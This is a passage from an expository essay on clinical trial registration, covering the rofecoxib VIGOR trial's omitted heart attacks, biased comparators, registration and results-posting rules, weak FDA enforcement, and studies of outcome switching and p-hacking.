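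However, naproxen's protective effect would have had to be implausibly large to explain the result. By the FDA medical officer's broader count of cardiovascular events, naproxen would have had to reduce the risk by 58%, compared with 25 to 30% for aspirin. Janet Woodcock of the FDA later told PBS that there had been "very little evidence" for a protective effect, and that the agency's advisers had decided they did not know the cause. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* used observational studies to estimate the relative risk with naproxen at 0.86. If rofecoxib had been harmless, VIGOR should then have found a risk about 1.16 times as high with rofecoxib as with naproxen. In the combined randomized trials available by the end of 2000, the risk of heart attack was 2.3 times as high with rofecoxib as with its comparators.

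A placebo-controlled trial eventually settled the question, though Merck had started it to see whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the colon. According to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had events such as heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. *Failing the Public Health* (2004) says the discovery came "only by happenstance".

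A second problem with VIGOR was that Merck stopped counting heart attacks for the article before it stopped counting stomach events. The gap was a month according to CMAJ (2006), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, though one investigator remembered about two weeks. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors of the journal that had published VIGOR, disclosed in *Expression of Concern* (2005) that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib.

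| Heart attacks | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, as published | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| All patients, with the three added | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Patients with no need for aspirin, as published | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Patients with no need for aspirin, with the three added | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |

Thomas Schnitzer, a VIGOR investigator, argued in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that four times the risk and five times the risk are essentially the same. That is fair for the overall figure. But the VIGOR article had also reported, as reassurance, that the difference was not significant among patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin, and all three missing heart attacks were in that group. With them included, the difference is still just short of significant (confidence interval 0.91 to 12.78), but the interval was too wide to be good evidence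 of safety with or without the extra cases.

### Registered in full and still biased

Comparing a registry entry with the published article can reveal that researchers switched an outcome after seeing the results, but not that the comparator was unfair from the start. A company could register a trial against 12 mg of risperidone, run exactly that trial and report every planned outcome, and it would have complied in full. An AI developer could likewise register a test so easy that its model could not fail, or one too weak to reveal anything.

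Whether registration can expose a favorable choice depends on when the sponsor made it. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of celecoxib, a drug similar to rofecoxib, in which the researchers reported fewer ulcers after six months. They already had results for the full twelve months, which showed no advantage over the comparators. A registry entry specifying a twelve-month follow-up would have exposed the omission. If the sponsor had planned a six-month trial from the start, it could have published the same favorable result without departing from its registry entry.

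Heres and colleagues question a harder case, a trial of weight gain in which the sponsor compares its own drug, known to have little effect on weight, with a rival known to cause a lot of weight gain. The sponsor chooses this comparison before seeing any data from the trial, but it can predict the outcome from other trials. I would count this as bias built in beforehand, because a registry entry for the new trial would show no change of plan. Entries and results for the earlier trials would at least help a reader see that the outcome was hardly in doubt.

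The VIGOR cutoff is an even harder case. According to an earlier CMAJ article, Merck said the three heart attacks came after a "pre-specified" date. Claire Bombardier, the lead author, said Merck had fixed the date before those heart attacks occurred. But she also said that the trial's independent safety board had noticed a trend in cardiovascular events a few weeks before the study closed, and that Merck chose the earlier date to comply with the board's recommendations. Schnitzer says the board chose the date itself. If whoever set the date knew about the trend, results had already influenced the plan, even though the three heart attacks had not yet happened. A time-stamped amendment would have shown when the date was set, and perhaps by whom, but it would not have answered the editors' other objection, that counting harms for a shorter time than benefits was an "untenable feature of trial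 design" regardless of when Merck decided on it.

### Catching a bad design in time

Registration can help indirectly with an unfair design, because a public plan gives critics a chance to object while the sponsor can still change it. A psychiatrist who sees that a trial allows 12 mg of risperidone can complain before anyone takes it. This works only if the entry is detailed enough, and it may name the rival drug without saying how fast doctors will raise the dose. The sponsor can also ignore the complaint. Once a trial is under way, critics will often have to choose between accepting its flaws and giving up its data. FDA advisers discussed Pfizer's trial of celecoxib against ibuprofen and naproxen while it was still running. According to Pink Sheet's *NSAID Safety Review*, they saw flaws but wanted it to continue because they expected its data to be far better than the alternatives.

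Medicine therefore relies on other people to judge a trial's design. Ethics committees must approve a trial before it starts, and they can reject one in which doctors already know which treatment is better. But their main job is to protect participants, and a trial can be safe and still uninformative. An ethics committee at every VIGOR center approved the protocol, even though it lacked a heart analysis.

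Regulators have more leverage because they decide whether the drug goes on sale. Companies can ask the FDA or the European Medicines Agency for advice on outcomes, comparators and trial length before they begin, and the FDA sometimes agrees to a design in writing. Heres and colleagues suggest letting these agencies correct obvious flaws in head-to-head protocols, and asking the rival drug's manufacturer to recommend its dose. But regulators usually ask whether a drug works and is acceptably safe, and a company can often show both without showing that the drug beats the best alternative.

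Independent funding removes the sponsor's commercial motive but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Some critics of CATIE, a large antipsychotic trial funded by the US government, attributed olanzapine's better results to unequal doses. MDedge's *CATIE’s surprises* reports that patients took an average of about 20 mg of olanzapine, while the average for ziprasidone was 30% below the equivalent dose.

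Health-technology assessors, who advise public health systems and insurers on which treatments are worth paying for, scrutinize the comparator most directly. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence compares a new drug with the care that patients would otherwise receive. In Germany, a committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers names the appropriate comparator, and a company that cannot show an added benefit over it has a much weaker case for a high price. Assessors usually see a trial only after it is finished, but companies expect the assessment and can ask the German committee in advance which comparator it will require.

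## What trial registration rules require and how far sponsors comply

Registering a trial is much easier than satisfying an ethics committee or a regulator, because nobody has to approve the design. Even so, a general requirement came about 20 years after the first well-known proposal. Most sponsors now register their trials, but they comply much less well with the duty to post results, which lawmakers added later.

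### From a proposal to a legal duty

In 1986 John Simes, an Australian cancer researcher, called for an international registry of clinical trials. He had pooled trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer. In the published trials, patients on a combination of drugs lived significantly longer than patients on a single drug, but the combination had no significant advantage in trials that researchers had entered in a cancer registry before the results were known. A complete registry would let reviewers find every trial of a treatment, including those with disappointing results.

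In 1997, the US Congress required a public registry of clinical trials, mainly to help people with serious diseases find experimental treatments. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in February 2000. The law set no penalty for companies that failed to register their trials, and most of the early entries were for trials sponsored by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that runs the registry.

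New York's lawsuit against GSK over paroxetine ended in August 2004, when the company paid $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online. A month later, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members edit *The Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and other leading journals, announced that its members would not publish any trial unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials starting from July 2005, and researchers with trials already under way had until September 13 of that year to register them.

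ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the editors of leading journals made registration a condition of publication, and 22,714 a month after the rule took effect, according to *Evidence of selective reporting bias in hematology journals* (Wayant, Scheckel and colleagues, 2017). Registrations rose by 73% even though the editors had no legal power over sponsors. The rule worked because a company has to decide whether to register a trial before it knows the result. To be able to publish its successes in a leading journal, it also has to register the trials that will fail.

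The quality of the new entries was less impressive than the jump in their number. Many were for trials that had already started. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), who ran ClinicalTrials.gov and first reported the figures, found that companies had left the primary outcome blank for about a quarter of the trials they registered during those months.

In 2007, Congress broadened the legal duty to register trials. The law covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates, but not the earliest safety studies. A sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, so it can comply with the law and still register too late for the journals. It must also post results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement for the primary outcome. A federal rule that took effect in January 2017 extended the duty to post results to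 products the FDA never approved.

Other authorities adopted similar requirements. In 2008, the World Medical Association amended the Declaration of Helsinki, its statement of research ethics, to require that trials be registered before they enroll their first participant. The declaration has no legal force, but ethics committees use it. Under the European Union's 2014 regulation, which has applied since January 2022, companies apply for permission to run a drug trial through a database that also serves as the public registry, so registration is part of getting permission to start.

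Britain used to rely on ethics committees and official policy to get clinical trials registered. Jones Day's *UK Clinical Trials Enter a New Regulatory Era* (2026) explains that failing to register was not in itself a criminal offense. Since April 28, 2026, sponsors of drug trials have had to register each trial before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever comes first, and to publish a summary of results within 12 months of the trial's end. Breaking either rule is now an offense unless the sponsor has a deferral or waiver, according to *Research transparency requirements for clinical trials* from the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics committees.

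### What a registry entry fixes

The journal editors' rule calls for 20 items of information from a list that the World Health Organization (WHO) has since lengthened slightly. For the invented migraine trial, the most important items might read as follows.

| Field | Entry | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date of registration | Supplied by the registry | Whether the sponsor has given the true start date |
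| Participants | 400 adults with at least four migraine days a month | The reasoning behind the number, and when the trial may stop early |
| Treatment | 50 mg of the new drug daily | How quickly doctors will raise the dose |
| Comparator | Placebo | Which painkillers patients may take during an attack |
| Primary outcome | Change in migraine days per month | What counts as a migraine day, and the statistical method |
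| Time frame | From the start to week 12 | Which days count toward the week 12 figure |
| Secondary outcomes | Pain severity, days off work, nausea | Any correction for multiple tests |

The entry would expose a switched outcome or time point, but it doesn't specify the analysis. Suppose the statisticians could handle missing diaries in three ways, adjust for age or not, and count a migraine day from two hours of pain or from four. All 12 possible analyses would be consistent with the entry, so the company could choose the one with the most flattering result.

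The 2017 US rule partly closes this gap by requiring sponsors to upload the protocol and analysis plan, but they can wait until they post the results. Critics therefore cannot object beforehand, and must rely on the dates in the documents to know that the plan came before the results.

Drug regulators see much more than the registry shows. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States gives the FDA the protocol, its amendments and the analysis plan, and usually the data for individual patients, so that agency statisticians can rerun the analysis. The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, and Turner's team used those reviews to check the antidepressant trials. If a company abandons a drug, outsiders may have little more than the registry entry.

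### How amendments stay visible

A sponsor can edit its entry at any time. WHO-approved registries must time-stamp each change, as Wayant and colleagues explain, and ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions. If a sponsor changed its registered outcome from migraine days to pain severity and then reported pain severity in the published article, the current entry would match the article, and only a reader who opened the history would find the original outcome.

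The WHO's search portal, which combines about 20 registries, does not always clearly show earlier versions of a registration or the stage at which a sponsor changed it, according to Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*. Wayant's team found two blood cancer trials whose researchers had changed the registered outcomes after publishing the article. The time stamp on a change also doesn't show when the sponsor learned the results. A change two months before the trial's completion date is probably innocent in a blinded trial, but more worrying in one where everyone knew which treatment each patient was receiving.

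Some changes also need official approval, but the authorities may not look closely at why the sponsor wants them. *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), which sets out the new British rules, creates a fast track called Route B for certain protocol changes. Sponsors can use it to change a trial's primary objective if they know of no significant new safety concern. Approval is then automatic unless the authorities raise concerns within 14 days, according to HRA's *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* (2026).

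### Getting sponsors to register

Ethics committees are well placed to enforce registration because a trial cannot start without their approval. British committees made registration a condition of approval long before the 2026 law. HRA's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026) covers all 1,346 trials the committees approved in 2024. Researchers reported that 94% were registered or about to be. They reported that another 4% were unregistered and gave no reason. These self-reported figures do not show how many trials were registered before recruitment began.

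Funders can enforce registration rules by suspending payments, as the Medical Research Council (MRC), a British government funder, began to do for improperly registered trials in February 2020. MRC's *Review of clinical trials* reports that compliance with its registration policy was 56% over the previous three years and then rose to 98%. But the policy requires particular registries, which do not include ClinicalTrials.gov, and all 141 trials in the review were in some public registry. The threat of suspension therefore mostly persuaded researchers to use a registry the MRC accepts, which is a smaller achievement than the figures suggest.

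American funders have a similar power but have used it less. The inspector general of the US health department found in 2022 that the NIH had kept funding researchers who had failed to post the results of earlier trials.

Journals still publish unregistered trials despite their own rules. Shang and colleagues examined 362 randomized trials that 12 journals on digestive and liver disease published from 2017 to 2021. Researchers had registered 312 of them, 249 before enrollment began, so only 69% met the standard that the editors announced in 2004. Ten of the journals said that registration was compulsory, but 41 of the 282 trials they published (14.5%) were unregistered. The share was 7% in the two most prominent of these ten and 21% in the other eight, so a researcher whom a leading journal turns away can evidently publish in a less careful one.

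Wayant and colleagues found a similar proportion in five journals on blood diseases. Of 128 eligible trials published from 2010 to 2015, researchers had registered 83 (65%) before enrollment and another 26 during enrollment. When a trial is registered late, readers can't rule out that someone had already seen the results. Published trials may also be registered on time more often than trials overall. Shang and colleagues cite a study that found that only 41.7% of randomized trials entered in WHO-approved registries in 2018 were registered in advance.

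### Getting sponsors to post results

Sponsors comply less with the rules once a trial has ended, because they no longer need the ethics committee's permission and have usually spent the grant. A journal may require a registration number, but a sponsor that doesn't want to publish loses nothing if the journal would refuse its paper.

The most careful study of the US law is *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), in which DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre followed 4,209 trials whose results were due. The table lists their figures alongside more recent ones, including some for France from Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

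| Trials | Time allowed in the count | Share with results |
|---|---|---|
| US law, due by 2019 (DeVito and colleagues) | One year, the legal limit | 41% |
| The same trials | Any time | 64% |
| UK, ended in 2023 (HRA) | 12 months | 32%, with 24% unknown |
| MRC-funded, completed at least two years ago (MRC) | 24 months | 71% |
| France, public sector, completed in 2021 (Prescrire) | Three years | 21% |
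| France, private sector, completed in 2021 (Prescrire) | Three years | 69% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the MRC counts any public report of the findings, while the others count results in a registry. Registration of MRC trials improved sharply once funding depended on it, but the share reporting within 24 months has hardly changed since earlier reviews.

In the United States, the share of trials whose results are overdue has fallen since 2020, when it was 36%. The FDA (2026) put it at 29.6% for trials highly likely to fall under the law. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), by the campaign group TranspariMED, reports that an independent tracker puts it at 21.5%. Some of this improvement may come from sponsors posting very late. Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved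 from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting still exceeded the one-year limit.

### Fines that nobody has paid

The 2007 law lets the FDA fine sponsors that fail to register or post results. The agency first sends a private warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does nothing, the agency may send a public notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem before it risks a fine. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* gives the maximum as $15,107 a day, so a sponsor that stayed noncompliant for a year after the 30 days could owe about $5.5 million.

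The FDA has rarely gone beyond the first step. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page names the eight recipients, who include individual doctors and small companies, and lists no penalties against them. In October, the agency wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). TranspariMED's account, updated in November 2026, reports that the FDA has never imposed a fine.

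Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, more than the agency had sent in the previous decade, and to fine sponsors that ignored formal notices. The FDA (2024) agreed to make pre-notices public but would not commit to fines, citing its discretion, as Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. Some of these sponsors may have submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality checks. The agency described the messages as a chance to comply voluntarily before it considered further action. Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED and had recommended this approach, expected it to make hundreds of missing results public. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the petition,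 worried that it might be "more symbolic than substantive", and the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch thought the FDA should simply impose fines.

TranspariMED blames much of the inaction on the wording of the law, because FDA staff have to study each trial's files to determine whether the law covers it. This would explain why the FDA's count of missing results differs from the independent tracker's. It explains less well why the FDA has not issued any fines, since the agency had already done that work for every trial on which it issued a formal notice. The prospect of a fine may have been enough to make some of those sponsors report their results, but it has not been enough for the thousands that never received a notice.

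Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise such companies, think that happens in a limited number of cases and that most lapses come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibilities. The overall figures support the lawyers' view. In France, private sponsors posted results far more often than public institutions, which have less money at stake, and DeVito and colleagues also found that companies complied better than universities and hospitals. But a compliance rate cannot show whether a company with a good overall record is withholding the few results that would hurt it most.

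A sponsor can post its results on time and still present a different primary outcome in a journal article from the one it registered. US law requires it to post results for every primary and secondary outcome in its registry entry, and the FDA can penalize it for knowingly submitting false information to the registry, but neither rule covers journal articles.

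## Whether registration reduced biased reporting

Registration should make it harder for a company to leave a trial unpublished, because the public already knows the trial exists, and harder to change the outcomes it reports, because anyone can look up the original ones. There is some evidence that companies now publish more of their trials with disappointing results, but much less that researchers have stopped changing outcomes. Registration makes these changes detectable, but that deters researchers only if somebody checks the registry and acts on what they find, and journals often do neither.

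Nobody has randomly assigned trials to be registered or not, so all of this evidence is indirect. Researchers have compared articles with registry entries, compared results from before and after registration became normal, and looked at fields outside medicine.

### Articles that contradict the registry

The most common kind of study compares published trials with their registry entries and counts the trials whose primary outcome differs. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 such studies, which typically covered about 65 trials each. In the median study, the primary outcome differed in 31% of trials, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 17% to 45%.

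Some of this variation comes from which version of the registry entry the researchers used. The median was 26% in the eighteen studies that used the entry as it stood when the researchers searched, and 41% in the six that used the outcome the sponsor had registered before enrolling anyone. Jones and colleagues infer that researchers often edit the entry later to match the article. The two groups of studies covered different trials, so the difference doesn't prove this. However, in *Outcome reporting bias in randomized-controlled trials investigating antipsychotic drugs* (2017), Lancee, Lemmens and colleagues found that researchers in 20 of 48 trials had changed their registered outcomes after the trial began. The edits came three years after registration on average, and none of the articles mentioned them.

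The next table adds two studies of more recent articles. *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting* (Fleming, Koletsi and colleagues, 2015) examined five leading medical journals, and Shang and colleagues examined the 12 journals on digestive and liver disease.

| Trials | Registry entry used | Different primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Six studies in the review by Jones and colleagues | Before enrollment | 41% (median) |
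| Eighteen studies in the same review | Current at the time of the search | 26% (median) |
| 137 trials in leading journals, 2013 (Fleming and colleagues) | Not specified | 18% |
| 48 antipsychotic trials (Lancee and colleagues) | Latest | 23% |
| 285 digestive and liver trials, 2017 to 2021 (Shang and colleagues) | First | 27% |

The figure was 62% in the Danish trials from before the journals' rule, but the apparent improvement since the 1990s could come entirely from using a less detailed document. Chan's team compared articles with full protocols, while the later studies used registry entries, which contain less for an article to contradict. If the entry for the migraine trial gave its primary outcome only as "migraine", almost any article about the trial would match it. In the studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, a median of 15% of entries had a missing or unclear primary outcome.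 They also cite an earlier Cochrane review that included both kinds of comparison. Studies that used protocols found discrepancies in 33% to 67% of trials, while studies that used registries found them in 18% to 31%.

Comparing trials registered on time with trials registered late avoids this problem. Among the digestive and liver trials, 25% of those registered on time had a discrepancy, compared with 34% of those registered late. In the leading journals, the figures were 16% and 33%. Both differences favor timely registration, but neither is statistically significant, and Fleming and colleagues had only 15 late trials. Careful researchers are probably also more likely to register on time.

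Better compliance with registration rules hasn't obviously led to fewer discrepancies either. Shang and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of digestive disease trials, in which 37% of trials had been registered in advance and 14% had discrepancies. In the newer study, 80% of the registered trials had been registered in advance, but the discrepancy rate was 27%. The earlier study covered only prominent journals, which could explain some of the difference.

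### Whether the changes favor good results

Some of these discrepancies will be innocent. Eight of the studies in the review by Jones and colleagues examined whether the changes had helped to produce a statistically significant result. In the median study, half of the changes had. The true share may be higher, because in some studies as many as half of the changes were impossible to classify. Classification is difficult because an article that omits an outcome usually omits its result as well.

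Shang and colleagues found a similar share, but their figure depends on an assumption about missing results. They excluded 20 late-registered trials from the 76 with discrepancies, and judged that the change favored significance in 32 of the remaining 56 (57%). In 15 of those 32, the researchers had dropped or demoted a nonsignificant primary outcome. Where an outcome was missing from the article, Shang's team assumed it had been nonsignificant, since researchers tend to publish significant results. This is reasonable, but it presupposes the bias that Shang's team was trying to measure. Without counting those 15 as favoring significance, the share falls to 17 of 56 (30%).

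The 32 also include 13 trials with a significant new primary outcome, although the study lists only four trials with a new primary outcome in its count of discrepancies. Presumably most of the 13 had measured the registered outcome at a different time, which was the most common discrepancy. None of the 76 articles explained the change, so readers couldn't tell whether it was justified.

Other studies found no sign of bias. In the leading journals, the published primary outcome was significant in 48% of the trials with a discrepancy and 49% of the rest. But only 25 trials had a discrepancy, so the true difference could be about 20 percentage points in either direction. The comparison is also indirect, because it shows how often the published outcome was significant, not whether it replaced a nonsignificant one.

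Lancee and colleagues found that seven of 14 newly introduced primary outcomes (50%) were positive, compared with 68% of all published primary outcomes. If the trial researchers had been searching their data for successes, the new outcomes should have been positive more often than that. But 14 outcomes are very few, and the study could include only the 48 of 136 completed trials in the registry for which they found a matching article. A company that had left its failures unpublished would have had less need to switch outcomes in the trials it published.

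The evidence on funding is more consistent. Nine of the studies in the 2015 review compared industry-funded trials with others. Eight found no significant difference in discrepancies, and the ninth found fewer in the industry-funded trials. Fleming's and Lancee's teams also found no difference. These results fit the Danish evidence that selective reporting is common among researchers in general, and they suggest that a registry aimed only at companies would miss much of it.

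### Fewer successes in large heart trials

If researchers used to choose their primary outcomes after seeing the data, forcing them to choose beforehand should have made successful trials rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found such a decline among 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

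Researchers registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in ClinicalTrials.gov before publication. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to call those outcomes primary, they could have reported success in about half of the later trials, which is close to the earlier rate.

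However, much else changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin consider several rival explanations:

- **Harder comparators.** The later trials might have used established drugs as comparators more often. But 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo, so this explains little.
- **Better ordinary care.** Patients in both groups of a modern trial already receive effective treatments, which leaves less room for a new one to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could account for some of the fall.
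- **Weaker drugs.** Fewer new heart drugs reached the market after the late 1990s. Kaplan and Irvin doubt that this matters, because nearly all of the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.
- **A different role for the funder.** Outside researchers initiated most of the earlier trials, while the NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones. It may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

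Going by the outcomes listed in the paper, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a surrogate primary outcome, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This difference doesn't explain the fall in the success rate, though surrogates might have made success easier in the earlier period. Among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the rate still dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

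A more serious problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, according to the start dates in the paper. The researchers must have registered those trials while they were already running, in some cases years after the start. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have affected their original choice of outcomes. Researchers published the results of two of the trials in 2000, within months of the registry's opening.

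Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. They also didn't compare the earlier articles with the original protocols, which would have shown how many of the 17 successes came from switched outcomes. The fall also did not happen everywhere. In Flacco's team's sample from 2011, companies had registered most of their trials and still usually got favorable results.

### Newer antidepressants

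The antidepressant trials allow a better comparison, because the FDA's files contain the original result of every trial. In 2022, Turner and colleagues repeated their earlier study with 30 trials of four drugs that the agency had approved from 2008 to 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 positive, about the same share as in the earlier study, and all 15 appeared accurately in journals. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older ones.

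Turner's team does not separate registered from unregistered trials, but its list of trials gives a registry number for each one that had one, so readers can sort the 15 negative trials by whether they were registered.

| Negative trials | Published as negative | Published as positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without a registry number | 1 | 0 | 6 |

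Every negative trial with a registry number was published in a journal in some form, while six of the seven negative trials without one were not. We would expect this pattern if registration made it harder to leave trials unpublished. But the numbers are small, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so those five may reflect a single decision about what to publish.

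The two registered trials published as positive both tested desvenlafaxine, and neither had succeeded. A single article combined them and used a different statistical method from the planned one to account for patients who had dropped out. The combined result was significant and appeared in the abstract, while the separate failures appeared several pages into the results. Registration had not prevented this, and a basic registry entry would not have exposed the change of method.

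Turner and colleagues think that registration and related rules probably played a major role in the improvement. They acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have caused it anyway. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, and a company may find it harder to leave a large trial unpublished.

Researchers can also look for signs of p-hacking in the results themselves. The economists Adda, Decker and Ottaviani did this in 2020 for drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and a column on the economics website VoxEU summarizes their findings. They converted each result to a z-score, which is the effect divided by its standard error. In the invented migraine trial, the difference of 0.9 days has a standard error of 0.4, so the z-score is 2.25. A result is significant at the 5% level when its z-score passes 1.96. If researchers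 kept adjusting their analyses until they barely reached significance, there should be a pile of results just above 1.96 and a shortage just below it, but the economists found no such pile.

They did find statistically significant results more often in phase III trials, the large ones that companies run last before seeking approval, than in the smaller phase II trials. Much of this difference doesn't reflect biased reporting, because companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II. That explains almost all of the difference for large companies, but only part of it for small ones.

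The absence of a pile of results at the significance threshold, a z-score of 1.96, is reassuring about the results that sponsors post in the registry. It doesn't show that registration was responsible, since all of the trials were in the registry, and it is weak evidence about journal articles. Selective reporting need not produce a pile, because someone who picks the best of 20 outcomes may find one well above the threshold. For example, the result for the question on depressed mood in Study 329 had a p value of 0.001, or a z-score of about 3.3, so it would not have contributed to a pile at 1.96.

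### Registered reports and detailed plans in other fields

Psychologists and economists have tried stricter forms of registration. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

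The difference is large, but the comparison can't separate the effect of reviewing the plan in advance from that of guaranteeing publication. The researchers also weren't a random sample. Someone who doubts a famous finding has good reason to choose a registered report, because an ordinary journal might reject a failed replication. Many of the registered reports were replications, but even among those that weren't, only about half had positive results, so replications don't explain most of the difference.

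The American Economic Association opened a registry for randomized experiments in 2013. It resembles the medical registries but requires less. Abrams, Libgober and List (2020), in *Research Registries*, examined 1,792 experiments that began after January 1, 2014. Researchers had registered only 47% of them before starting, and had attached an analysis plan to only 11%.

The entries were vague as well. Assistants scored how specific the outcomes were in 300 of the advance registrations, on a scale from 0 to 5. An outcome such as "health" would score 0, "number of fruits consumed" would score 2, and the number of bananas that students eat at school each week in the spring would score 5. The typical outcome scored about 2, compared with about 3 in a sample of 300 early entries from ClinicalTrials.gov.

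The assistants found a paper for 119 of the economics registrations. On average, 90% of the primary outcomes in a paper matched the registered version, but a description as loose as "price paid" is easy to match. About a quarter of the papers also highlighted an unregistered outcome, and a similar share left out a registered one.

The economics registry accepts entries at any time, even after the results are known. A researcher can therefore wait, register the experiment if it succeeds and leave it unregistered if it fails. Abrams and colleagues found 98 researchers who had registered several experiments late, on dates at least three months apart, so most of them presumably knew about the registry and chose to wait. In the paper's mathematical model, banning late entries could increase total registrations. Some researchers would stop registering, but others who now wait would have to register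 beforehand or not at all. The ban would not make entries more specific, so Abrams and colleagues also propose that researchers upload the documents they already wrote for their ethics committees.

They are also skeptical of medical registries, whose success they call "largely a myth", but they note one partial exception. A 2020 paper by Oostrom on psychiatric drugs found that legal requirements to register trials may have reduced a sponsor's influence on how effective its drug appeared. The likely reason is that negative results became harder to hide, which fits the pattern in the newer antidepressant trials.

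*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* by Brodeur, Cook, Hartley and Heyes examines whether a more detailed plan helps, using 15,992 test results from randomized experiments in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. The results of preregistered experiments had almost the same distribution as those of other experiments, so registration by itself seemed to make no difference. But experiments with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

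This may be the most useful finding for anyone designing a registry, because it comes from comparing two degrees of commitment within the same field and period. It is only a correlation, though. Economists who write a full plan may already be more scrupulous, or may run larger experiments that need less p-hacking to produce a publishable result. But it is plausible that the plan itself helps, since an entry like "price paid" rules out so little.

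### Who checks the registry

Peer reviewers can check an article against its registry entry before publication. Mathieu and colleagues surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed an article about a clinical trial, and only 34% had looked at the registry. The most common reasons the others gave were a missing registration number and a lack of time, and 13 had assumed that the journal had already checked. The share among all reviewers may be lower, because many respondents reviewed for prominent journals and people who care about registration were probably more likely to answer.

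In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues at Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the pre-trial protocol or, if none was public, with the registry entry. The trials' researchers had correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They had also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

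The CONSORT reporting guideline allows researchers to change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change. The Oxford team counted any disclosed change as correct. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had at least one undisclosed discrepancy, and the team wrote to the journals about all 58.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
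| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 (online only) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. Only one of the 58 letters is known to have led to a formal correction, in the *BMJ*.

The editors gave various reasons for not acting. *JAMA* said errors in registry entries were mainly a matter for the people who run the registries. The *New England Journal* said any interested reader could compare the documents, a task that took the Oxford team one to seven hours per trial. Both journals said they lacked space to print every planned outcome, although their articles included several unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also disputed some of the team's findings on a trial of a hepatitis C drug, but its editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after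 treatment.

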